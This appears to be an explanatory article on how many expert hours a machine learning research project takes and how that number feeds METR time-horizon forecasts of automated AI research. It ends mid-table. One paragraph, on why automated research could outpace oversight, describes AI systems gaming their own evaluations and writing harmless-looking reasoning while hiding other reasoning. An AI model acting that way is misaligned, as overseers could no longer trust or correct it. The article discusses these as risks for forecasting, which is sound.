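# How long a machine learning research project takes a human expert, and its use as a threshold for AI research automation

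## The argument from project length to automated research

A machine learning research project is the work behind a paper: choosing a question, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and writing them up. People who forecast the automation of AI research care how long this work takes because they already rate AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. An AI that could complete a project that takes a researcher three months would seem able to do much of a researcher's job, though it might still not have automated AI research.

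In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Filan asked Rein, a researcher at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can handle, whether a measurement of three months would mean AI had begun to improve itself in a runaway loop. Rein called it an open question and said METR had only heuristics. One was that concern would rise a good deal at about 40 hours of human work, because it would then be at least plausible to hand AI systems weeks' worth of work.

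A firmer yes rests on four premises:

1. A typical publishable project takes N hours of expert time, meaning hours of work by a skilled person, without nights, weekends and waiting.
2. An AI that reliably finishes tasks of N hours can carry out such a project.
3. An AI that can carry out such projects can automate much of AI research.
4. Automated AI research could speed progress beyond what people can oversee.

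Good timesheets would settle the first premise. The size of N matters because forecasters look for the threshold at the point where the trend in the length of tasks AI can handle reaches N. By the arithmetic in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in task lengths shifts a forecast by about two years if that length doubles every seven months. A tenfold error in N has the same effect. If the length doubles every four months, which Rein thought a better fit for models since 2024, the shift is closer to one year.

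The second premise is that an AI that can complete tasks of a given length can also complete research projects of that length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or irreversible mistakes. None scored above 8, while they rated writing a good research paper at 9 to 15.

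"Automate" in the third premise can mean several things. METR's July 2026 note on what it calls expenditure horizons observes that AI agents outperform people on a small budget but fall behind on a large one, because extra spending helps people for longer. If agents stopped falling behind in all of frontier AI development, they would meet many definitions of automated AI research. An AI could complete paper-sized projects and still miss that standard. Kwa and colleagues, however, thought substantial automation likely once AI could handle tasks that take people tens of hours. If they are right and N is several hundred, AI will do a good share of the research before it can finish a typical project alone.

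Rein argued for the fourth premise by starting from the inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, money and skilled labour. In some economic models, progress becomes very rapid once AI supplies the labour. A company moving that fast might be too rushed to notice its safety checks failing. A new system might understand its own evaluations well enough to game them, or write out harmless-looking reasoning while doing other reasoning that nobody can detect. Rein also worried about power concentrating in one organisation. The main doubt, which Rein also raised, is that limited computing power and data may hold progress back however much labour AI adds.

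### Hours, weeks and months

Forecasters measure project length in working time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 hours, because people cannot work around the clock, and divide an engineer's annual salary by 2,000 hours to get an hourly rate. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, likewise equates two work-years with 4,000 hours.

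| Period | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Work-week | 40 hours |
| Work-month | about 167 hours |
| Three work-months | about 500 hours |
| Work-year | about 2,000 hours |

Three calendar months contain almost 2,200 hours, more than four times the number of working hours. Calendar time also overstates the effort on a project when a researcher has more than one, since someone who splits three months equally between two projects puts only about 250 hours into each.

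### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Length is an odd measure of ability for people, since a good programmer can write both short and long programs. The AI Futures Project says it suits AI because people usually do better on a hard task when given more time, whereas an AI stops improving with more time if the task is beyond its horizon. METR's explanation is that AI agents fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step.

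Kwa and colleagues based the measurement on 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. Another 97 were problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven were research-engineering problems of eight hours each. In one, the solver repairs a language model with scrambled internal word representations. A program scores every task.

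METR then times skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly by contractors with about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8) instead of five, which limits the effect of one slow worker. For the research problems, METR fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 other tasks.

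METR leaves out failed human attempts because people failed for reasons that had little to do with difficulty, such as lacking a particular tool, getting bored, or giving up early to move on to better-paying tasks. Leaving out these failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

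Next comes the AI. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and β and h are estimated from the fit. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

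For an AI with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task, 50% on a ten-hour task, 23% on a work-week and 3% on a 500-hour project. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

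Because of this gap, the forecast depends on what "reliably" means in the second premise. If it means 80%, and the same ratio holds for much longer tasks, an AI needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 to 3,000 hours before it reliably finishes 500-hour projects. A forecast based on when the 50% horizon reaches 500 hours would give a much earlier date. Stricter standards are even harder to check. METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

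The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI with a horizon of N hours might similarly be reliable on some kinds of project and consistently fail at others.

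The curve also rests on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another flat or steep stretch between a work-week and a work-year. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. It added far longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human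 Work* (2026) that the newest models complete tasks of about one work-week, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that they remain weaker on work that requires judgment.

### What the hours refer to

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an AI with a three-month horizon need not work for three months. Nor does running for three months show that an AI has a long horizon.

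A collection of short jobs does not count as a long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Research projects contain both kinds of work, so when measuring task length, a 500-hour project that includes 200 hours of labelling data by hand is closer to 300 hours.

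The hours a project takes also depend on how well the people doing it already know the work. METR's contractors start each task without prior familiarity, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues gave some of them real faults to fix in METR's own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it; one repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have suggested. Researchers deep in a project resemble the maintainers. If they log 500 hours, a skilled outsider might have needed many more, and the outsider's figure is the one to compare with a time horizon. The ratio would probably be lower for a whole project, because it comes from a handful of small repairs in which learning the code takes up most of the time.

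### Where the idea came from

The word "horizon" goes back to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. Cotra's estimate was a product of three terms:

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", a second of its own experience. The last term is the number of rounds of experience the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters P. H, the "effective horizon length", is the length of one round, meaning the average amount of experience needed to determine whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares this to the feedback loop in learning a skill, which lasts under a second for balancing a pole on one's hand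 and months or years for running a company.

Cotra called H the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, raising it from a second to a year multiplies the estimated training compute by about 30 million. But H describes what training requires, and a job that takes a person a long time can still have a short horizon. A customer-service call, one of Cotra's examples, may last several minutes, but the right reply depends mostly on what the customer has just said, so a model could learn from much shorter stretches. Cotra suggested that longer reasoning might be learned the same way, if researchers could train a model on short steps and chain them together.

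The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the present usage draws more on Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who proposed the term "t-AGI" in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a t-AGI is a system that outperforms most human experts at most tasks when the experts have time t to do them. Ngo expected a one-month AGI to write large software applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues cite this as one reason for extrapolating their trend to one work-month. They also note that new employees begin to produce economic value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire the background knowledge that a job requires.

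METR's measure is less demanding than Ngo's. A one-month time horizon requires a 50% chance of success on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas a one-month AGI has to beat most experts at most intellectual work.

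## What counts as one research project

The number of hours in a research project depends on when the project begins and ends, and on whose hours count. A narrow count might start when the first author settles on an idea and stop when the team submits the paper. A fuller count might add earlier reading, failed ideas, and the work of everyone who helped. The fuller count can easily be four times as large, which would move a forecast by 14 months if time horizons double every seven months.

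### The phases of the work

O*NET is a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks that each involves. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to show which parts of AI research a machine could do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list, which divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of AI agents by these phases, defines each in a line. In an ordinary machine learning paper they come to roughly this:

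| Phase | Work in an ordinary paper |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing the question, and later whether to continue or give up |
| Design | Turning the idea into a method and a plan of experiments |
| Build | Writing and debugging code, preparing data |
| Run | Launching training and evaluation runs, fixing the ones that crash |
| Analyze | Interpreting results, looking through individual errors, studying other people's work |
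| Communicate | Meetings, figures, the paper itself, replies to reviewers |

Some of Epoch AI's tasks are rarely part of the work on a single paper. "Run", for example, also covers keeping large computing clusters working and serving models to the public.

The phases take very different amounts of time. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, who described planning as vital but quick, and engineering and debugging as slow. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but one who worked at large scale painstakingly tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet. The phases also overlap, since an odd result can send a researcher back to form a new hypothesis and write new code. A record of the time spent on "the experiments" alone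 will therefore include some planning and miss some debugging.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a doctoral student, two co-authors and a supervisor develop a way to train a language model to indicate when an answer is uncertain. Once the team has its final method, the student spends 250 hours on it: 20 on planning the experiments, 110 on code, 20 on runs, 50 on analysis and 50 on writing.

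### Reading and discarded ideas

Those 250 hours don't include the time spent finding the idea. Some real records also leave it out. For example, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) collected records from researchers who carried out ideas assigned to them.

Writing up a research idea is fairly quick. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote up one idea, which took them 5.5 hours on average, with a range of 2 to 15 hours. At that rate, a researcher who writes up ten ideas and pursues only one still spends 55 hours on the write-ups. Testing an idea takes much longer, and *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that many promising ideas take significant labour and computing power and turn out not to work.

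Failed attempts often lead to the idea that works. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces how the ideas behind eight pieces of research changed. In one, the researchers wanted a model to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. Their first version showed that copying facts from a table was easy to learn from so few examples, but producing good language was not. They kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a language model already trained on other text. The hours spent on the first version belong in the count, because without it the team would not have known what to change. But papers usually leave such attempts out, so readers cannot work out the hours from the published result.

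AI systems can discard far more ideas than people can. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which AI generated about 5,000 ideas and 21 led to real advances, or about one in 240. At 5.5 hours each, a person would need about 1,300 hours just to write up 240 ideas. People have to be more selective, so the length of a human project should include the time spent on the ideas people actually try, even if an AI would try far more to reach the same result.

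In the invented project, the student spends 60 hours reading and comparing ideas, then 90 hours on two versions of the method that fail. Including these hours brings the total to 400.

### Failed projects

Some projects never produce a paper at all. A laboratory that wants to know what a paper really costs has to spread the hours lost on these projects over the ones that succeed:

cost per paper = S + A × f / (1 − f)

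S is the length of a successful project, A is the time spent on an abandoned one, and f is the share of projects the laboratory abandons. If the invented team abandons one project in three, after 400 hours on average, it abandons one project for every two papers it produces, which adds 200 hours to each paper.

The published literature is a poor guide to how often research projects fail. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to fluid flow equations. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse.

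Social science has better records of abandoned projects. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) uses data on 249 studies funded by the US National Science Foundation, of which 9.2% produced no reported results. Including studies whose results nobody wrote up raises the share to 27.3%. If each abandoned project took 400 hours, counting that time would add 40 hours to each paper at the lower rate and 150 at the higher. Machine learning researchers may abandon more projects than social scientists, since they can often start one without applying for a grant, but they may also give up sooner.

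It makes more sense to leave out failed projects when comparing project length with a time horizon. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although only 61% of attempts succeeded in HCAST, which supplied 97 of its original tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If the failures had taken as long as the successes, counting their time would make the tasks about 1.6 times as long. The time horizon already allows for AI failures through its 50% or 80% success rate. Adding human failures would overstate the project's length.

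### Co-authors and supervisors

Most papers have several authors. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, which covers three leading machine learning conferences, reports an average of about five authors for papers submitted to ICLR and a median of four for most types of paper. One co-author may work on a paper for months while another only comments on a draft, so multiplying the first author's hours by five would not give the project's total hours.

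An AI that does a whole project alone must also do the co-authors' work, so their hours should count. However, the total can overstate how hard the project is as a single task. METR describes a time horizon as an amount of serial labour, meaning work done one step after another. If a co-author tests rival methods while the student builds the new one, the co-author's work adds hours without lengthening the chain of steps. Meetings also inflate the total, because an hour-long meeting of four people uses four expert hours, and a lone researcher would not need it. Timesheets rarely show which work could have been done in parallel, so the total is the practical choice.

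Supervisors usually spend few hours on a project but give it a lot of direction. The researchers Owen interviewed partly divided planning by seniority, and a junior researcher may just carry out an adviser's idea. In that case, leaving out the adviser would remove little of the time but most of the "decide" phase. METR's tasks do not settle how much guidance an AI should get. None of them involve a back-and-forth with a person, so METR cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no manager at all.

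In the invented project, one co-author spends 130 hours testing rival methods and the other spends 40 preparing data. The supervisor spends 40 hours on meetings and drafts. Together they add 210 hours.

### Code and know-how from earlier work

Most teams build on existing work. If the invented team uses training and evaluation code that took its laboratory 600 hours to write and that serves four papers, a quarter of that time adds another 150 hours to the project. By the same logic, the project would also include a share of the years other people spent writing the free software the team uses, and there would be no natural place to stop counting.

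A project's length can fairly easily exclude the time spent writing existing code, because the team can give the same files to an AI. Know-how is harder to pass on. Someone who has worked with a dataset for a year knows which labels are wrong and which settings make training crash, but may never have written any of it down. Kwa and colleagues found that the people they timed spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, even on tasks chosen to need little background.

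An experienced team's hours understate what a skilled newcomer would need, as with METR's maintainers and contractors. It is better to record the hours the team worked and note how familiar it already was with the subject. Adding the time it spent on past learning would not correct the understatement, because much of what it learned has nothing to do with the new paper.

### Review and the publication bar

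A finished paper can range from a short workshop paper to one accepted by a leading conference. Workshops often take preliminary work, so the invented team could skip most comparisons with rival methods and save perhaps 100 hours. The main conferences are more selective. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions, or 27%, down from 32% the year before. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or about 25%.

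A rejected paper can still be a finished project, so these rates do not mean that three quarters of submissions are unfinished. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) tracked the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 72 later appeared at the AAAI conference, 57 at AISTATS and 33 at ICML. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Conferences can also reach different decisions on nearly the same work. *Position* (2025), which calls for conferences to publish critiques of earlier research, reports that NeurIPS had rejected a paper that later won a 2025 best paper award at ICLR. The winning paper's senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions.

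Two projects of the same length and quality can end up on different sides of the publication bar. The bar still matters for the count, because a team aiming at a main conference will usually run more experiments than one writing for a workshop.

Peer review also creates work after submission. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, divides research into eight stages, which include replying to reviewers and revising the paper. The invented team spends 60 hours on this work after submitting its paper to a conference, 20 on replies and 40 on extra experiments. Those hours are part of getting the paper published, but the team had already completed a piece of research when it submitted the paper.

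### Waiting for experiments

A training run that takes three days adds three days of calendar time to a project, but only one hour of expert time if the researcher needs an hour to launch it and check the logs. The researcher can spend the rest of the three days on another project or away from work. A faster computer would shorten the calendar time without changing the expert time.

A project's elapsed time can be much longer than the time spent actively working on it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent's project that lasted about ten weeks. Queueing and training took up roughly 90% of that time, so the agent was active for about 170 hours. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where AI agents try to improve other AI systems, waiting for training and grading took between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time, depending on the agent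 and the test. The share is probably lower for human researchers, because they take longer to do the work between runs.

*AI research and waiting* observes that a well-scheduled experiment should waste little of a researcher's time, but that some waiting is normal while the code is still being developed. For example, a five-minute test run is too short for most people to start something else. Timesheets probably include many of these short gaps, so even careful records will somewhat overstate expert time.

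### The full count

With every charge added, the invented project is about four times as long as the student's work on the final method:

| Added to the count | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Student's work on the final method | 250 | 250 |
| Reading and comparing ideas | 60 | 310 |
| Failed versions of the method | 90 | 400 |
| Share of abandoned projects | 200 | 600 |
| Co-authors | 170 | 770 |
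| Supervisor | 40 | 810 |
| Share of earlier code | 150 | 960 |
| Replies and revisions | 60 | 1,020 |

These totals all describe the same paper, and the right one to use depends on the question. A student planning a semester needs the 400-hour total. The head of the laboratory, who pays for everything, needs the 1,020-hour total. A forecaster asking whether an AI could do the project needs the total for the work the AI would have to do if it had the same code and were free to choose its research question.

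From here on, an end-to-end project means research from choosing the question through experiments to a finished paper that meets a stated publication bar. Its length is the total expert time of everyone who works on it, including supervisors. This includes time spent reading for the project and working on versions of the idea that fail. It excludes time spent on separate projects that the team abandons, on developing code and know-how the team already has, and on waiting for runs. The count stops when the team submits the version that the conference or workshop accepts, so it includes experiments added after a rejection but not replies and revisions after that last submission. If the first conference accepts its paper, the invented project takes 610 hours, or about 3.7 work-months.

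## Hours recorded or estimated for whole projects

Si and colleagues at Stanford University came closest to measuring an end-to-end project when they paid 43 researchers to turn assigned ideas into short papers. The researchers took 103 hours on average, or 2.6 work-weeks. Other figures range from 8 to 661 hours and come from personal time logs, experts' guesses and times for parts of a project. Much of that range is due to differences in the work covered and the standard of the result.

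### The Stanford execution study

Si and colleagues ran the study to test whether research ideas written by a language model turn out as well as human ideas once someone carries them out. Each participant picked preferred topics from a list of seven in natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text. They then received a random idea on one of those topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, that is, of wording or arranging its instructions. Such projects need no large-scale training or data collection.

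Participants had three months to run the experiments, document their code and write a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, so someone who worked the average 103 hours received $2,660. Si and colleagues also covered computing costs and let participants publish the results as their own.

Of the 66 people who began, 43 finished. One participant's idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 left for personal reasons. If people whose projects were taking longer were more likely to leave, the true average is somewhat higher than 103 hours.

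| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | 19 | 24 |
| Mean hours | 112.6 | 93.7 |
| Median hours | 120 | 104 |
| Mean overall review score (out of 10) | 4.00 | 3.41 |

The median is higher than the mean in both groups, so a few quick projects probably pull the means down. The 19-hour gap between the groups may be due to chance, as Si and colleagues say they would expect that much variation with so few participants.

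There are 500 working hours in three months, so a forecaster who took the three-month window as the project's length would overstate the 103 hours of work almost fivefold.

Participants had an average of about 15 papers each, although at least half of those who worked on human ideas had five or fewer. They rated their familiarity with their topic at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. On the reviewers' version of that scale, a 3 means having read several papers on a topic without publishing on it. In this respect they resemble METR's contractors more than researchers deep in a project, so their hours are easier to compare with a time horizon than a laboratory's own timesheets would be.

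Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from, with four or five reviewers for each project. On their form, an overall score of 4 means a passable paper that a major conference would reject, and a 6 means a paper just above the acceptance threshold. The average project scored 4 or lower. Si and colleagues reprint eight randomly chosen papers, with average scores from 2.3 to 5.3.

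The low scores reflect the ideas as well as the time spent on them. Participants could not change the core method, so if it failed, they had to write up the failure. A researcher without that restriction might have tried something else. One reviewer gave a low score because an elaborate method for making a model empathetic did little better than a basic empathy prompt. More hours on the same method would probably not have helped with that, but they could have helped with other complaints, such as comparing a method only with the simplest alternatives or reporting numbers without explaining them.

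Several participants later developed their projects into paper submissions, and at least two of these papers appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2025, one with a single author and the other with eight. The 103 hours may therefore leave out some of the work needed to publish even at a workshop.

### What the 103 hours leave out

Participants did not have to find a research question, so the total omits the time usually spent first on reading and on ideas that are later discarded. They did some of the design work, making about three changes to each idea on average, usually to the datasets, models or measures. One participant had to drop a dataset that did not exist. Si and colleagues checked every proposed change, much as a supervisor might, and the total also omits their hours.

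Some of the changes made the projects smaller. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge a model's output, but the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these ideas proposed adapting a model's answers to different cultures and having native speakers rate the results. A reviewer of the finished paper objected that, without human ratings, it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Collecting the ratings would have answered the objection but made the project longer.

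The figure also excludes the time needed to bring a four-page paper up to main-conference standard and to run any experiments added after a rejection. The number of hours needed to raise a review score from 4 to 6 is unknown.

Hourly pay may have had the opposite effect, because it gives people little reason to hurry. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR pays its contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, partly for finishing a task faster than everyone else. METR expects this to push its task lengths toward a lower bound. The Stanford projects might have taken fewer than 103 hours on those terms.

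The missing work probably matters more than the pay, since it includes most of the "decide" phase and everything that separates a rejected paper from an accepted one. 103 hours is therefore a reasonable lower bound for an end-to-end project, and it comes from a fairly light kind of machine learning research.

### Time logs

Pankratz kept a fuller count in another field, described in *It takes 242,516 minutes to do a PhD*, by timing a whole doctorate on how people acquire language. The total was 4,042 hours, or about two work-years, including courses, teaching and four research projects. One of the projects took 661 hours, or nearly four work-months. That figure includes false starts, as the definition of an end-to-end project requires, but not anyone else's hours. It may not carry over to machine learning, where the experiments are different. It does suggest that a single doctoral project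 can take several times the Stanford average when the researcher also has to find the question and recover from early mistakes.

The same log shows how long a project can take in calendar time. For another of the four projects, Pankratz ran the only experiment in July 2022 and submitted the paper late that year. Revisions after peer review followed in 2023, and the paper came out in 2024.

Schiffels (2019), a researcher outside machine learning, logged more than 90 hours completing and submitting one paper that involved many people. Those hours included emailing co-authors, requesting supplementary material, adding edits and discussing how to restructure the text, while other people did the analysis and the main writing. That is almost as long as the average Stanford participant spent on an entire project, although a machine learning paper with four or five authors should need less coordination.

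Two recent logs come from researchers who had AI do much of the work. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a study of how well language models write multiple-choice questions, which took about 80 hours of a researcher's time over ten days:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 8 |
| Getting and formatting data | 10 |
| Building and running the software | 42 |
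| Designing the evaluation | 12 |
| Checking and interpreting results | 8 |

AI agents wrote all the questions, but building and running the software still took more than half of the researcher's time. None of the five categories covers writing the paper.

The other log covers an operations research project. In *KAYROS*, Rascoussier (2026) reports spending more than 100 hours in about two weeks on a program that plans routes for delivery vehicles and on a first report about it. Rascoussier, then a third-year doctoral student, chose the algorithms and reviewed the work, while AI models made about 10,000 calls at a cost of more than $4,000. The hours are a rough personal tally and exclude the planning Rascoussier had done over the preceding years.

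Neither log shows how long the project would have taken without AI, which is the figure to compare with a time horizon. That figure would presumably be higher than the hours logged.

### Expert estimates

Some developers and testers of AI research systems have asked experts how long a person would take to do the same work as the systems. These figures are guesses, because nobody timed a person doing the work.

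The most detailed guess concerns biomedical data science. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, an AI system that searches smartwatch and phone data for signs of depression or insulin resistance and then drafts a paper. Fifteen experts read reports by CoDaS and three other AI systems, without knowing which system wrote each one, and estimated how many days a person would need to do equivalent research.

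Their average was 37 person-days, with a standard deviation of 23. The median was 40 and the range was 5 to 90. At eight hours a day, the average is about 296 hours, or 1.8 work-months. Kim and colleagues break it down as follows:

| Phase | Mean person-days | Hours at eight a day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | 7.8 | 62 |
| Building machine learning models | 7.6 | 61 |
| Preparing the data | 7.1 | 57 |
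| Reviewing the literature | 6.6 | 53 |
| Interpreting the results | 4.1 | 33 |
| Turning raw data into useful measures | 4.0 | 32 |

Without the literature review, which the Stanford participants could largely skip, the estimate is still about 245 hours, more than twice the Stanford average. The work may in fact take longer than the Stanford projects, since one of the datasets held 4.55 million hourly records, and preparing data like that takes more work than downloading a standard test set. But the project is also incomplete, because the data already existed and the experts were not asked to allow time for choosing the question.

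The estimates also lack a fixed standard of quality. An expert who pictures a rough analysis will give a lower number than one who pictures a publishable study. The 15 experts gave 34 responses, so some answered more than once, and 13 of the responses came from sessions in which they were judging a weaker system than CoDaS. The average of 296 hours suggests that experts expect such work to take weeks or months, but it is much less precise than it looks.

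Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) give a far lower estimate in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They used the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, to produce seven papers on reducing the energy use of recommendation algorithms. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. They estimated that an undergraduate would need at least 20 to 40 hours to produce something similar, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20.

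Beel and colleagues' own experience suggests that the bottom of the undergraduate range is optimistic. A third-year student on the team spent about 15 hours writing the starting code for the AI Scientist, which was under 300 lines long and trained one simple algorithm on one small dataset. A student with 20 hours in total would then have five left for the idea, the experiments and the paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because the code had to follow a special format and was used for all seven papers. The estimate is also for papers that the team expected reputable conferences to reject. Ten hours is therefore not a sensible value of N for publishable research, though it may be enough to produce something that looks like a paper.

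It is hard to know whether guesses like these are usually too high or too low. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that using AI cut the researchers' effort in reproducing computing experiments by a factor of four to six. The researchers compared their hours with their memory of how long similar work took by hand, and they warn that this method may overstate the human time. By contrast, one of Schiffels's logged projects took perhaps twice as long as Schiffels would have guessed, mostly because of email. People may remember the difficult parts of research well and forget the routine parts, in which case the error would depend on how much of each a project contains.

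### Times for parts of a project

Tests that compare AI with people provide more careful timings, but only for some of the work. The broadest, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), tests replication, which means reproducing the results of a published paper. It uses 20 papers selected for a talk or a spotlight at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The person or AI attempting a replication receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at the authors' code. They must write all the code from scratch, including a single script that reproduces the results on a fresh machine.

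Starace and colleagues score an attempt by splitting each paper into 69 to 1,963 small requirements. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether it runs, and some whether the results match. Each requirement passes or fails, and the final score is the weighted share of requirements that pass.

For the human comparison, they recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. The eight made three separate attempts at each of four papers, choosing the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time and could use AI assistants. After a week, Starace and colleagues kept the best attempt at each paper and gave that person up to three more weeks. One of those attempts ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts had an average score of 41.4% after 48 hours:

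| Type of requirement | Average score after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Correct code | 72.4% |
| Code that runs as required | 20.4% |
| Matching results | 8.9% |

Nobody finished a replication in the 48 hours, so that figure doesn't measure how long one takes. Dividing 48 by the 41.4% score gives 116 hours, which assumes a constant rate of progress that there is no good reason to expect. The score weights each requirement by its importance rather than the time it takes, and most of the remaining work is getting the results to match. A perfect score may also be unrealistic, since Starace and colleagues found that even the original authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs.

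The 48 hours also include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. A single ten-hour overnight run would make up about a fifth of the total, so the participant may have worked well under 48 hours.

Even so, the result suggests that strong conference papers take longer than the Stanford projects. The people replicating the papers started with a description of a working method, so they did not have to invent one, try versions that failed or write a paper. After 48 hours, they still had most of the results to reproduce. The original researchers had advantages too, including familiarity with their own methods, but it would be surprising if they had completed all of their work in only 103 hours.

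METR's RE-Bench research-engineering problems cover a smaller piece of research. According to Kwa and colleagues, people had eight hours to get the highest score they could, whereas on METR's other timed tasks they worked until they reached a set standard. The eight hours therefore do not show how long any problem takes to solve fully. Participants also had AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

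Most RE-Bench problems come with a program that scores the solver's current solution. Researchers rarely have such a program, and must work out for themselves whether a result is good and what to try next.

Few people have been timed on tasks longer than a day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, the version of METR's task set before the November 2026 update. Only five of their lengths come from timing people; the rest are estimates. So when forecasters compare a project of several hundred hours with an AI's time horizon, both numbers may be based largely on judgment.

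### The figures side by side

Forecasts are fairly sensitive to which of these figures is used for N. Replacing the Stanford average of 103 hours with the CoDaS estimate of 296 hours adds about one and a half doublings. That would delay reaching the threshold by 11 months if time horizons double every seven months, or by six months if they double every four.

| Source | How they got the figure | Work included | Quality reached | Hours |
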